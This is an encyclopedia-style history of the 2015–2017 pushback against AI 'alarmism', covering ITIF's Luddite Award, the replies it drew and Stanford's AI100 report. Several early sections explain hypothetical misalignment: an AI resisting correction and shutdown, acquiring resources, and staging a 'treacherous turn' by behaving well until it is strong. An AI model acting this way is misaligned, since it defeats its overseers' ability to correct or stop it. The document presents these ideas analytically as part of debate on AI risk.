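# Institutional and industry pushback against AI "alarmism", 2015–2017

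## The warnings that the critics were answering

In 2014 and 2015 several famous people, among them the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates, warned publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could one day escape human control and do enormous harm. Over the next two years a Washington think tank, a Stanford panel of experts, the Obama White House and the leaders of some large technology companies pushed back. Some thought the danger was too remote to deserve attention, while others thought the warnings themselves did harm by frightening voters and politicians away from a useful technology. The critics called the people who gave the warnings "alarmists".

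A few terms recur throughout the dispute. *Narrow AI* (or specialised AI) is a system built for one kind of task, such as recognising speech or playing the board game Go. *General AI* could do most intellectual tasks that people can, without being rebuilt for each one. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Only narrow AI existed in 2015. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Those who saw such a risk in superintelligence pointed to the *control problem*, which is how to make sure that an AI more capable than its makers still does what they want.

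The control problem is easiest to see in an example from *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Engineers give an AI the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". While the AI is weak, the only way to reach that goal is to do roughly what the sponsor had in mind, so it answers questions helpfully and makes money. Every improvement in the system improves the results. Then the AI becomes capable enough to find that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would meet the goal more fully and more reliably. Nothing has malfunctioned at this point. The goal as written left out most of what the engineers meant, and the omission cost them nothing until the system was good enough at its job. (The version that caught on with the public, which Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*,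 retold, has a superintelligence that just wants more paper clips.)

### Bostrom's argument

Gates and Musk both recommended the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, laid out its reasoning in a review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015).

Bostrom starts from the advantages of digital minds. Their owners can copy them, edit them, and add memory and processors, none of which works on a brain. So there is no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level. The mathematician I. J. Good had drawn the consequence in 1965: designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom puts this as a ratio:

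rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human developers. Past a "crossover point", most of it comes from the system itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort going into further improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence while the difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises quickly enough, growth slows down. Bostrom did not rule out a slow rise, but he considered a fast or moderate one a serious possibility. In that case, a single project might get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the whole world.

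The book relies on two claims about a superintelligence's goals. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could have counting blades of grass as its only aim. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Together they imply that a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would compete with humanity for resources and resist correction, even if it did not hate people.

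Bostrom also argued that good behaviour in testing would not show that an AI was safe. A weak AI with the wrong goal may do best by cooperating, either because misbehaviour would get it shut down or because it is not yet capable of pursuing its goal in the harmful way. Bostrom called the later change of behaviour the "treacherous turn". He also anticipated the charge of alarmism against anyone who objected at that late stage. By then, years of safer cars and more reliable robots would have taught everybody that smarter means safer, and one of the strikes against the objector would be "a history of alarmists predicting intolerable harm" and being wrong.

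Many of the critics' replies were about when advanced AI would arrive, but the argument for concern does not depend on it arriving soon. Bostrom wrote in his book's preface that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument", a line that the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later quoted against a critic in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The book reports surveys that asked AI researchers when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their combined median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom thought these answers put too little weight on later dates. Luke Muehlhauser, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group that works on the control problem), wrote in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*,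 for the World Economic Forum, that he and Bostrom both expected such machines later than most AI scientists did. They wanted to start early because they thought the research and coordination would probably take several decades too. In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), a short essay, Bostrom added a more practical reason: starting early would bring talented people into the field before the problem took clearer shape. He also granted that some easy solution might turn up, or that things might go well without special effort.

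The argument also had serious critics, quite different from those in the episodes below. As Brundage reports, the economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more spending on a technology reliably speeds it up, which weakens the link between effort and growth in Bostrom's ratio. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that AI might hit a wall of growing complexity that human intelligence may face as well. All three objections concern how fast and how far AI's abilities would rise. If they are right, people would have more time to notice and repair a badly chosen goal, and no one system would be so dominant, but a capable system could still have bad goals.

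### What Hawking, Musk and Gates said

Few people met the argument in that form. They met it in a handful of sentences from celebrities.

Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, spoke at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014. When an audience member asked about AI, he guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat", as Silicon Republic reported, and was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. His better-remembered line was "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He added that in stories about demons, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, noted that Musk had earlier compared AI with nuclear weapons.

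Hawking gave his warning in a BBC interview in December 2014, after the interviewer asked about new software for his speech system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest the next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he called such primitive AI very useful, but said that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." Like Good, he argued that a machine at the human level "would take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. The BBC also quoted a more optimistic developer, Rollo Carpenter, who expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time".

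Gates answered a question about superintelligence on Reddit on 28 January 2015 (Engadget, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015). His answer was the most measured of the three. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* printed it in full. Gates expected machines first to do many jobs without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well", and to become a concern "a few decades after that". He agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

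None of the three claimed in these remarks that the danger was close, and Gates placed it decades away. But the line about demons was more likely to spread than his timeline, and critics could quote it.

### Two open letters and a separate worry about jobs

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit founded in 2014, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. An open letter followed, which *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), dates to 11 January. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is milder than the headlines suggested, and does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". The signatories observed that AI was making steady progress, hoped it might help to end disease and poverty, and asked for more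 research on making AI systems robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

That mildness helps to explain who signed, since a person could sign and still think Bostrom badly wrong. Hawking, Musk and Bostrom signed, as did Yann LeCun of Facebook, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Guruduth Banavar of IBM and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Oren Etzioni also signed, and within two years he was among the best-known critics of the warnings.

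On 15 January Musk gave $10 million for a research programme run by FLI. CSER (2015) announced that most of the money was for technical work on AI, with the rest for related research in economics, law, ethics and policy. Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups had received shares of $7 million by July, with the Open Philanthropy Project as a further backer. A centre under Bostrom was to receive $1.5 million of Musk's gift. The largest sum to come out of the warnings in 2015 therefore went mostly to computer science research, which is some evidence against the charge that the warnings were hostile to technology.

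FLI's second letter, the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), was about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description. Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July. The signatories thought such weapons feasible "within years, not decades". They feared an arms race that would end with cheap autonomous weapons in the hands of terrorists and dictators, and they asked for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, announced that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed by the launch.

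That letter concerns weapons that would use narrow AI, and it does not discuss superintelligence. The danger is that owners would use obedient weapons to murder people, whereas the control problem is that machines might act in ways nobody wanted. The remedy is a treaty for the weapons and research for the control problem. The letter also raises a worry that the critics of "alarmism" shared, that AI weapons might provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI.

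A third fear was that ordinary, obedient machines would soon put millions of people out of work. This could happen without superintelligence or weapons, and Gates distinguished it from the long-term danger.

Much of the press did not distinguish between these three worries. The confusion is understandable, since the same institute had organised both letters and the same two or three famous names headed the coverage. GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) presented the weapons letter as a more forceful statement of the concerns in the January one. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes policies favourable to innovation, nominated "alarmists" for its annual Luddite Award. Blum, in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, told readers that they had earned the nomination by signing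 the weapons letter, but ITIF (2016) had listed the campaign against "killer robots" as a separate nominee. Gizmodo Australia counted Gates among the signatories of an FLI letter, though he is not among the prominent names that FLI lists under the January one. A reader of such coverage could easily mistake a good reply to one of the worries for a reply to all three.

### What AI could do at the time

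The critics often based their arguments on the AI of their day, all of which was narrow. The January letter cites "remarkable successes" in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation, self-driving vehicles and question answering. Bostrom had dictated fragments of *Superintelligence* to a speech recognition program, and noted that automated border crossings in Europe and Australia already used face recognition. Apple's assistant Siri could answer simple questions. AI still lacked common sense and a real understanding of language, and many researchers suspected that solving those problems would also mean solving general AI. Design News (2015) reported that Gates expected computer vision, speech understanding and translation to be "very good" within ten years.

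Researchers showcased AI's progress with games. A special-purpose algorithm and fast processors were enough for a machine to play chess like a grandmaster, though people had once supposed it would need broad intelligence. The resulting programs could only play chess. Go was harder for computers, and in 2014 Bostrom estimated that, at the current rate of improvement, programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. In March 2016, less than two years after his book came out, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

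Both camps could use that result. Sceptics could fairly call AlphaGo one more narrow system, since it could not play chess or hold a conversation. Those who warned about AI could point out that it had arrived years earlier than forecast by someone the critics thought too excitable about AI.

### The six episodes

Some of the episodes overlap in time.

- **December 2015 to January 2016:** ITIF nominates the "alarmists" for its Luddite Award, and they win the public vote.
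- **September 2016:** The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), hosted at Stanford, publishes its first report.
- **September to November 2016:** Etzioni publishes a survey of AI experts on superintelligence, and Dafoe and Russell reply.
- **October to December 2016:** President Barack Obama speaks about AI in an interview, and the White House issues its reports on the subject.
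- **2016 to 2017:** IBM and other companies describe AI as a tool that augments people.
- **March 2015 to July 2017:** The AI researcher Andrew Ng, and later Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, dismiss the warnings; the quarrel with Musk peaks after Musk's July 2017 speech to the governors of the US states.

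## The Luddite Award for AI alarmists

On 30 June 2015, half a year before the award, ITIF held a public discussion in Washington about whether the warnings were right. In its invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), ITIF mentioned that year's films about digital villains and asked, "But is the sky really falling?" Daniel Castro, a vice president of ITIF, opened the event. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder and president, argued on the panel and, by Russell's later account, also chaired it. The other panellists were Russell; Nate Soares, by then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; and the roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech. ITIF did not invite only allies. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, noted that Russell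 sat on FLI's board and that both Russell and Veloso had FLI grants.

Russell described the control problem to the audience. If a system takes in more information than you do, looks further ahead and has goals that differ from yours, "then you have a problem", he said, as CIO reported, and such a system might find a way to stop people from shutting it down. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Soares estimated that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars go into making AI more capable each year, and complained that very little time goes into making it conform to human goals. He added that he was not asking anyone to stop. Veloso doubted that anybody would combine skills such as language and planning into one general system, and pointed out that even a hair dryer carries some danger. Arkin called AI researchers "an arrogant crew" who needed outside help.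 The panel's guesses about when superhuman machines would arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015).

Atkinson wanted to double or triple AI research, which he expected to cure diseases and relieve poverty. He agreed that safety work should start now and, in CIO's account, that people should give up any benefit, however important, if the risk was too high. But he objected to how his guests talked about AI. InsideSources reported that he rebuked them for earlier statements suggesting to policymakers and the media "that we could all die". He thought talk of doomsday could cut off research funding or start a backlash that halted progress. Soares answered that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out the human race would be "a huge frickin' deal". He granted that the coverage was sensational, and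 said he found it hard to appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator.

The panellists nearly agreed on what to do. They all wanted AI research to continue, and Atkinson, like Russell and Soares, wanted some of it to address safety. They disagreed about whether a researcher who saw a small chance of catastrophe should say so in public.

### The nominations and the vote

On 21 December 2015 ITIF announced ten nominees for its second annual Luddite Award and opened an online poll. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. ITIF applied the word to anyone "who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies" (quoted in Price, 2015, *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*). The first award, announced in January 2015, went to the states that blocked Tesla from selling its cars (ITIF, 2015).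 Less than a year later, ITIF was calling Tesla's Elon Musk a Luddite.

The new nominees included "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, and ITIF (2015) named Musk and Hawking as examples in its announcement. Unlike the "alarmists", who had not banned anything, most of the nominees unrelated to AI were governments that had used their powers against some technology. For instance, California's governor had vetoed radio chips in driver's licences, and Ohio had banned red light cameras.

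In its separate nomination of the campaign against "killer robots", ITIF named Hawking again, along with the linguist Noam Chomsky. Atkinson also had a different argument against that campaign. As Gizmodo Australia reported, he thought that robots would spare soldiers' lives, and that armies might program them to attack only known enemy combatants, which could spare civilians too. Much of the press ran the two nominations together anyway. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, counted the signatories of the weapons letter among the winners, and described the letter as a warning about a superintelligence that might turn on its creators, a subject it does not discuss. (Atkinson was not careful about this himself. In a July 2016 article, HuffPost's *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that Musk, Gates and Hawking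 had expressed concerns about "killer robots", in a passage about machines exterminating humanity.)

On 19 January 2016 ITIF announced that the "alarmists" had won its month-long public vote with 27%. An even split would have given each of the ten candidates 10%, but nearly three-quarters of voters still chose another candidate. ITIF did not announce how many people had voted. The voters were self-selected, and some had presumably read the news coverage, in which Price and IBTimes UK both led with the famous names rather than red light cameras. ITIF asked people to pick the worst of its ten candidates, not whether the warnings were wrong, and anyone who thought Hawking was no Luddite had little reason to take part. The result therefore does not measure what the public thought about AI.

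Atkinson backed away from the label on the day he awarded it. Asked by himself whether Musk and Hawking were personally Luddites, he answered, "No, of course not." He called them pioneers who had done the public a disservice by demonising AI. He found it hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research, including safety research, as Musk, and objected to Musk's remark about summoning the demon. A distinction Atkinson had drawn a few weeks earlier better explains the nomination. NDTV's *Techno-Sceptics' Objection Growing Louder* (a reprint of a Washington Post article) reports that he worried less about people who fear anything new than about "soft Luddites", who say they embrace technology but want it to go slower, with more European-style regulation. Musk's wish for some regulatory oversight is closer to that second position.

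### Atkinson's case against the warnings

Atkinson gave his reasons briefly in the nomination text and at more length in a June 2016 report on five "myths" about AI. Some concern the danger itself, and others the effect of talking about it.

He began with a *distance argument*, the claim that dangerous AI is too far off to deserve concern now. In the nomination text, he accepted that people could debate whether machines would ever become fully autonomous, but he thought it beyond debate that this was "a long, long way off (more like a century than a decade)". In his report *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, Atkinson (2016) argued that computer chips were improving more slowly, that progress in AI outside deep learning was modest, and that minds and machines were too different for even major advances to produce a machine with human imagination or adaptability. He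 wrote that we would be lucky if machines became smart enough to make us a sandwich. He also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that people often see a machine perform one task well and mistakenly credit it with the broad competence of a person who could do the same task.

Brooks's point is a good reason not to be too impressed by a demonstration, but it doesn't imply a date. Atkinson's exception was also large, since deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on examples) was behind much of the progress that had excited people, including AlphaGo. He still grew more confident. In *Economic and Labor Force Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Atkinson (2018) told a California state commission that general AI was about as likely to emerge in the next century as an asteroid was to destroy the earth. That claim is far stronger than "more like a century than a decade",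 and stronger than slower chips could justify.

The report's best-known line is that AI systems "are no different than shovels or tractors". This is the *tool argument*, the claim that AI has no aims of its own and so stays under its users' control, as other tools do. But a few pages later Atkinson explained that machine-learning systems keep adjusting with experience, and that their decisions are harder to understand than those of older, rule-based programs. He was discussing bias, and argued that an algorithm only follows human instructions or reflects the data it learns from. This does not resolve the control problem, because in Bostrom's example of the project sponsor, the system does follow its instructions, and the harm comes from what the engineers left out of them. Atkinson was responding to a different fear, one close to the plot of the Terminator films. In the nomination text he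 had Bostrom predicting machines that "will seek to enslave or exterminate us", and in the report they "decide they are better off without humans". Bostrom's argument does not depend on machines being hostile.

Atkinson thought that even if human-level machines came, they would stay under control, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe" and their benefits outweighed their drawbacks, as with everything on the market. This describes most consumer products fairly well, but people often learn from accidents that a product is dangerous, and the maker then repairs or withdraws it. Atkinson's argument requires the builders to know beforehand whether a machine is safe. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn" they would not know, because the system behaves well while it is weak. The argument also assumes that somebody has done the safety research that Russell and Soares were asking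 for.

The award itself rested mostly on the *cost-of-alarm argument*, which Atkinson had already made on the June panel. It is the claim that public warnings do harm by cutting support for AI or provoking bad regulation. As he told it, famous people and others give warnings, and media hungry for clicks amplify them. The public, which understands little about AI, believes what it reads. Politicians then cut funding or restrict the technology, and its benefits come late. In the nomination text he feared that the only research money left might be for how "to control, rather than enable AI". He counted the losses as lower growth in incomes and slower progress in health care and the environment. (The claim that slowing AI costs lives and wealth is the *opportunity-cost argument*, and people can make it without blaming anyone's warnings.)

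By 2018 Atkinson was explaining such alarm with the "technology panic cycle", a theory ITIF had first devised for fears about privacy. In this theory, public alarm follows a bell curve, rising from trust through "Rising Panic" to a "Height of Hysteria", then falling as people use the technology and find it ordinary. He placed the United States in the rising phase. But a justified fear would look the same in that phase as a groundless one, and Atkinson's curve falls because he assumed that the fears were false.

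The argument that alarm harms research also doesn't show whether the warnings are true, since a true warning can frighten a funding agency just as a false one can. It is a reason to word warnings carefully, but a reason to say nothing only if the danger is very small. In January 2016, Atkinson predicted that alarm was "likely to erode support" for research, and did not claim that it had already done so. The Post's reporter thought he might be "worried prematurely", since a Senate bill to regulate self-driving cars had made no progress. A later section covers what happened to investment afterwards.

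### The innovation principle

Under the *precautionary principle*, governments act against a possible serious harm without waiting for full scientific certainty, even if this slows a technology down. Atkinson wanted them to follow an "innovation principle" instead, assuming that AI will be fundamentally good and addressing risks "if and when they arise, rather than slowing the technology". ITIF (2019) later developed this idea, arguing that governments should punish those who do harm and leave harmless uses alone, since "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits". It cited the early internet, which the US government regulated lightly, as a model, and European restrictions on Uber as an example to avoid. According to Digital Watch's *Policy-makers should embrace AI innovation instead of over-regulating it, report says*, ITIF would still accept regulation case by case where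 people can reasonably expect considerable damage and no other mechanism can deal with it.

The two principles are less opposed than they sound. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, borrows two terms from statistics. A type I error here is to stop an innovation that society should have had, and a type II error is to let through one that it should have stopped. In their weak forms, Kaivanto argues, both principles come down to counting the costs of both errors in full. (Atkinson used the same terms more loosely, to say that AI would make some mistakes and remove many others.)

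If the harm from a technology and the harm from delaying it both count, the dispute is about how large each is. The owner of a faulty hiring program can correct it, and waiting for proof that it is safe may well do more harm than the fault. But if nobody can switch an AI off, the correction has to be in place beforehand. The comparison also depends heavily on the probability of disaster. Soares's five percent was an illustration, not an estimate, but with about 7 billion people alive in 2015, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 350 million expected deaths, and few delays to a technology could do as much harm. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be seven deaths, and Atkinson would be right to oppose delay. The innovation principle therefore justifies ignoring the risk only if there are already other grounds for believing it is negligible.

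It is also unclear whom the principle was aimed at. FLI's January letter asked for research and did not propose slowing anything down.

### Four other "myths"

The last of the report's five myths was that AI would exterminate humanity. The others were that it would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, destroy privacy, and enable bias and abuse. Atkinson timed the HuffPost version for a White House meeting on AI, and in it he named some of the people he had in mind, including the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee on jobs and Cathy O'Neil, whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* was about to be published, on biased algorithms. They wrote about narrow AI used by employers, governments and companies, and had little in common with Bostrom, but Atkinson thought they were all spreading panic.

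His answers to them vary in quality. On jobs, he argued that nearly all AI is narrow, so it often takes over only part of an occupation. Where it does cut costs, the savings go into lower prices or higher wages, which people spend, creating jobs elsewhere. He therefore predicted a modest rise in productivity and no effect on the total number of jobs, a forecast examined in a later section. On privacy, he claimed that AI would have "no effect" because existing laws already cover the data. This does not follow, because a company can obey the same law as before and still learn far more from the same records, and Atkinson himself wrote that AI systems can and must analyse more information. On bias, he conceded much of what he was calling a myth when he acknowledged that the data may reflect bias and the results may discriminate. He replied that people are usually worse, which may be true but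 has to be judged for each system.

At the end of the report, Atkinson asked governments for significantly more money for AI research, including research on making AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent". FLI could have endorsed that request. ITIF's *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, sent in July 2016, urged policymakers not to succumb to "unfounded alarmist narratives" about AI as a social, economic or existential threat. A government could follow both pieces of advice if it took "safety" to mean ordinary reliability. But officials who have just heard that the dangers are myths are less likely to fund safety research.

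### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Russell and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the president of FLI, answered the nomination within three days. Both had a stake in the matter. Their reply, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015), addressed three claims they found in ITIF's text, and then the question of money.

They first objected to the word "Luddite". Thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the two open letters, Gates and Musk had spent their careers building new technology, and Musk had landed a rocket that week. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of computer science and control theory, had also thought that superhuman machines might be a problem. If all these people were Luddites, then "the word has lost its meaning". This is a good defence of the people, and Atkinson conceded as much in January.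 But it doesn't answer his argument, which was about the effect of their words. An eminent inventor can scare off funders as well as anyone, and probably better. Their more relevant reply was that the movement aimed to keep AI research going by keeping AI beneficial. They could point to funding of $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation.

On autonomous weapons, they compared the signatories to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. Biology and chemistry later flourished, and President Nixon had held that the biological ban would not harm American security. The comparison addresses ITIF's claim that a ban would hurt the field and the country, but not the claim that robots might save soldiers and civilians. It is also irrelevant to superintelligence.

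Russell and Tegmark's third answer, about research on long-term safety, is the best part of their reply. ITIF had declared it beyond debate that advanced AI was far off, but AI researchers surveyed on the question gave answers from "never" to "not very far off". Russell and Tegmark also gave Muehlhauser's reason for starting early, that the hardest questions might take decades to answer. Atkinson's argument that advanced AI is distant does not address this. He was worried that alarm would reduce funding for AI, but they suggested that the real damage to confidence in AI would come from a failure of control like the 2010 "Flash Crash", when the stock market suddenly plunged and automated trading played a part. On that view, safety research protects AI funding. They were less fair in saying that ITIF considered such research unnecessary. Atkinson had called the *worry* premature, but he had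 supported the research on the June panel, with Russell present.

They said bluntly that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years of debate, including a billion dollars for OpenAI, a new non-profit research company that Musk was backing. This counts against the prediction that warnings will drive money away, but less than it might seem, because investment could have risen for other reasons and still have been lower than it would have been without the warnings. It is also weak evidence about public funding, which was much of what concerned a think tank in Washington. They also objected on moral grounds that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to hide possible risks to humanity so as not to lose money. Atkinson never put it that way, but he had rebuked the panel for telling policymakers about a danger that some of its members believed in, and it is hard to see how those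 members could have satisfied him without keeping quiet about it.

### The award as a tactic

Another critique, ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, objects to the practice of giving such awards. First published on Medium in February 2016 and then on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, it compares them to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out every month from 1975 to 1988 to ridicule wasteful public spending. He often picked government-supported research, and Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, believed that the fear of public humiliation had discouraged researchers from taking risks. An innovation think tank had therefore adopted a kind of award reputed to discourage innovation.

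The blogger also denied that all innovation is good, and asked whether supporters of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, were Luddites. These examples count against any innovation principle that allows no exceptions. The post is not hostile to ITIF's wider cause, since the blogger thought many fears about genetically modified food and vaccines were baseless, and wanted ITIF to answer bad arguments by pointing out the errors. The post would be more persuasive without the remark that Atkinson had made no substantive contribution to science, which is the same kind of attack the blogger objected to.

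The post also suggests that ITIF wanted to please the technology companies that funded it. The Post reported in December 2015 that ITIF received about two-thirds of its funding from such companies. ITIF's recent donor list, *Our Supporters*, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those that gave more than $10,000. These companies stand to gain from light regulation, so readers have reason to check ITIF's claims carefully, though the funding doesn't make its arguments better or worse. The donors' interests are also mixed, since the same list includes Anthropic, an AI company, and Musk's SpaceX.

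## The Stanford One Hundred Year Study's 2016 report

A 17-member panel published AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* on 1 September 2016, seven months after the Luddite Award. Unlike Atkinson, whose opponents could point out that he was not an AI researcher, most of the panel's members worked in AI, and some were leaders of the field. The panel wrote at length about self-driving cars, hospitals and schools, and very little about superhuman machines, but its few remarks on those machines made the headlines.

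### From Asilomar to Stanford

The study grew out of an earlier attempt to answer public fears about AI. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested that researchers explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and redirect attention to shorter-term problems. It also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems might do. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers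 could estimate how likely one was.

At that time AI researchers openly called their field's progress disappointing. Bart Selman of Cornell, who had chaired the panel with Horvitz, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had felt no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

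Horvitz wanted to repeat the exercise for at least a century. He took the idea to Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted it that June. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*, Eric and Mary Horvitz created the endowment. The project, known as AI100, started in December 2014 and planned for a new panel to report about every five years.

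In the study's founding memo, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) proposed 18 topics, including "Loss of control of AI systems". He asked whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible, how it might arise, and what research would help people understand it. He thought such study could calm the public, either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. He partly sympathized with critics of alarmism, though he still wanted the danger studied. He expected the harm from adopting AI too slowly, in money and lives, to keep outweighing the concerns about it (the opportunity-cost argument). He also asked whether anxiety about losing control might slow or shut down valuable research (the cost-of-alarm argument).

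### A typical North American city up to 2030

A standing committee of seven, chaired by the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz and including Horvitz, chose the subject of the first report. Grosz and Stone (2018) later explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the committee had expected to have several years to prepare, but AI was entering daily life too fast for that. In the summer of 2015 the committee recruited Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, to lead the panel, which began work that autumn.

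The panel included Rodney Brooks, whom Atkinson had quoted with approval; Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Atkinson had accused of spreading panic about jobs; and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. Neither Bostrom nor Russell was a member. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists five of the 17 panel members and four of the seven standing committee members as participants, so many of the people involved had already taken part in the sceptical discussions of 2009.

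The committee chose everyday life in a typical North American city up to 2030 as the report's subject, which ruled out military uses. It had also considered a general survey of AI and a study of one technology, such as machine learning. The panel divided the subject into eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment. For each domain, it reviewed the previous 15 years and considered the next 15.

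The members first exchanged ideas online. They drafted parts of the report in one intensive day at the AAAI conference in February 2016. In July, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, they picked out the main messages to print in the margins. (Grosz and Stone date the July meeting to 2017, which must be a misprint, since the report came out in September 2016.) The finished text was 28,000 words long.

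Grosz and Stone acknowledge that the panel concentrated on specialised AI "rather than deliberating about generalized intelligence". The committee had good reasons to keep a rushed first study small, and a report about transport and healthcare in 2030 does not need a theory of superintelligence. But the narrow scope left two of Horvitz's topics, warfare and loss of control, almost unexamined.

2030 was also late enough that general AI could be relevant. In the surveys Bostrom had collected, the median researcher gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2040, only ten years later. The panel could reasonably have thought those researchers too optimistic about progress, but it would have had to explain why.

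### What the panel wrote about the danger

The panel's best-known statement, in the executive summary, is that it "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Hardly anyone disagreed, and even someone who believed that AI would probably destroy humanity in 2070 could accept it. Gates had placed the danger decades away, and Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough.

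The panel added that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that nobody was likely to in the near future. This forecast is bolder, because it rules out a kind of machine and not just a disaster, and more relevant to the control problem. A program that labels a photograph and then stops would gain nothing from extra resources or from resisting being switched off, whereas a system that pursues a goal for years might. But the forecast only covers the near future, and it leaves unclear whether "self-sustaining" goals include those supplied by engineers, as in Bostrom's example of the project's sponsor. Elsewhere the panel thought it unlikely that near-term systems would "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people", which again addresses a hostile machine more than a misdirected one.

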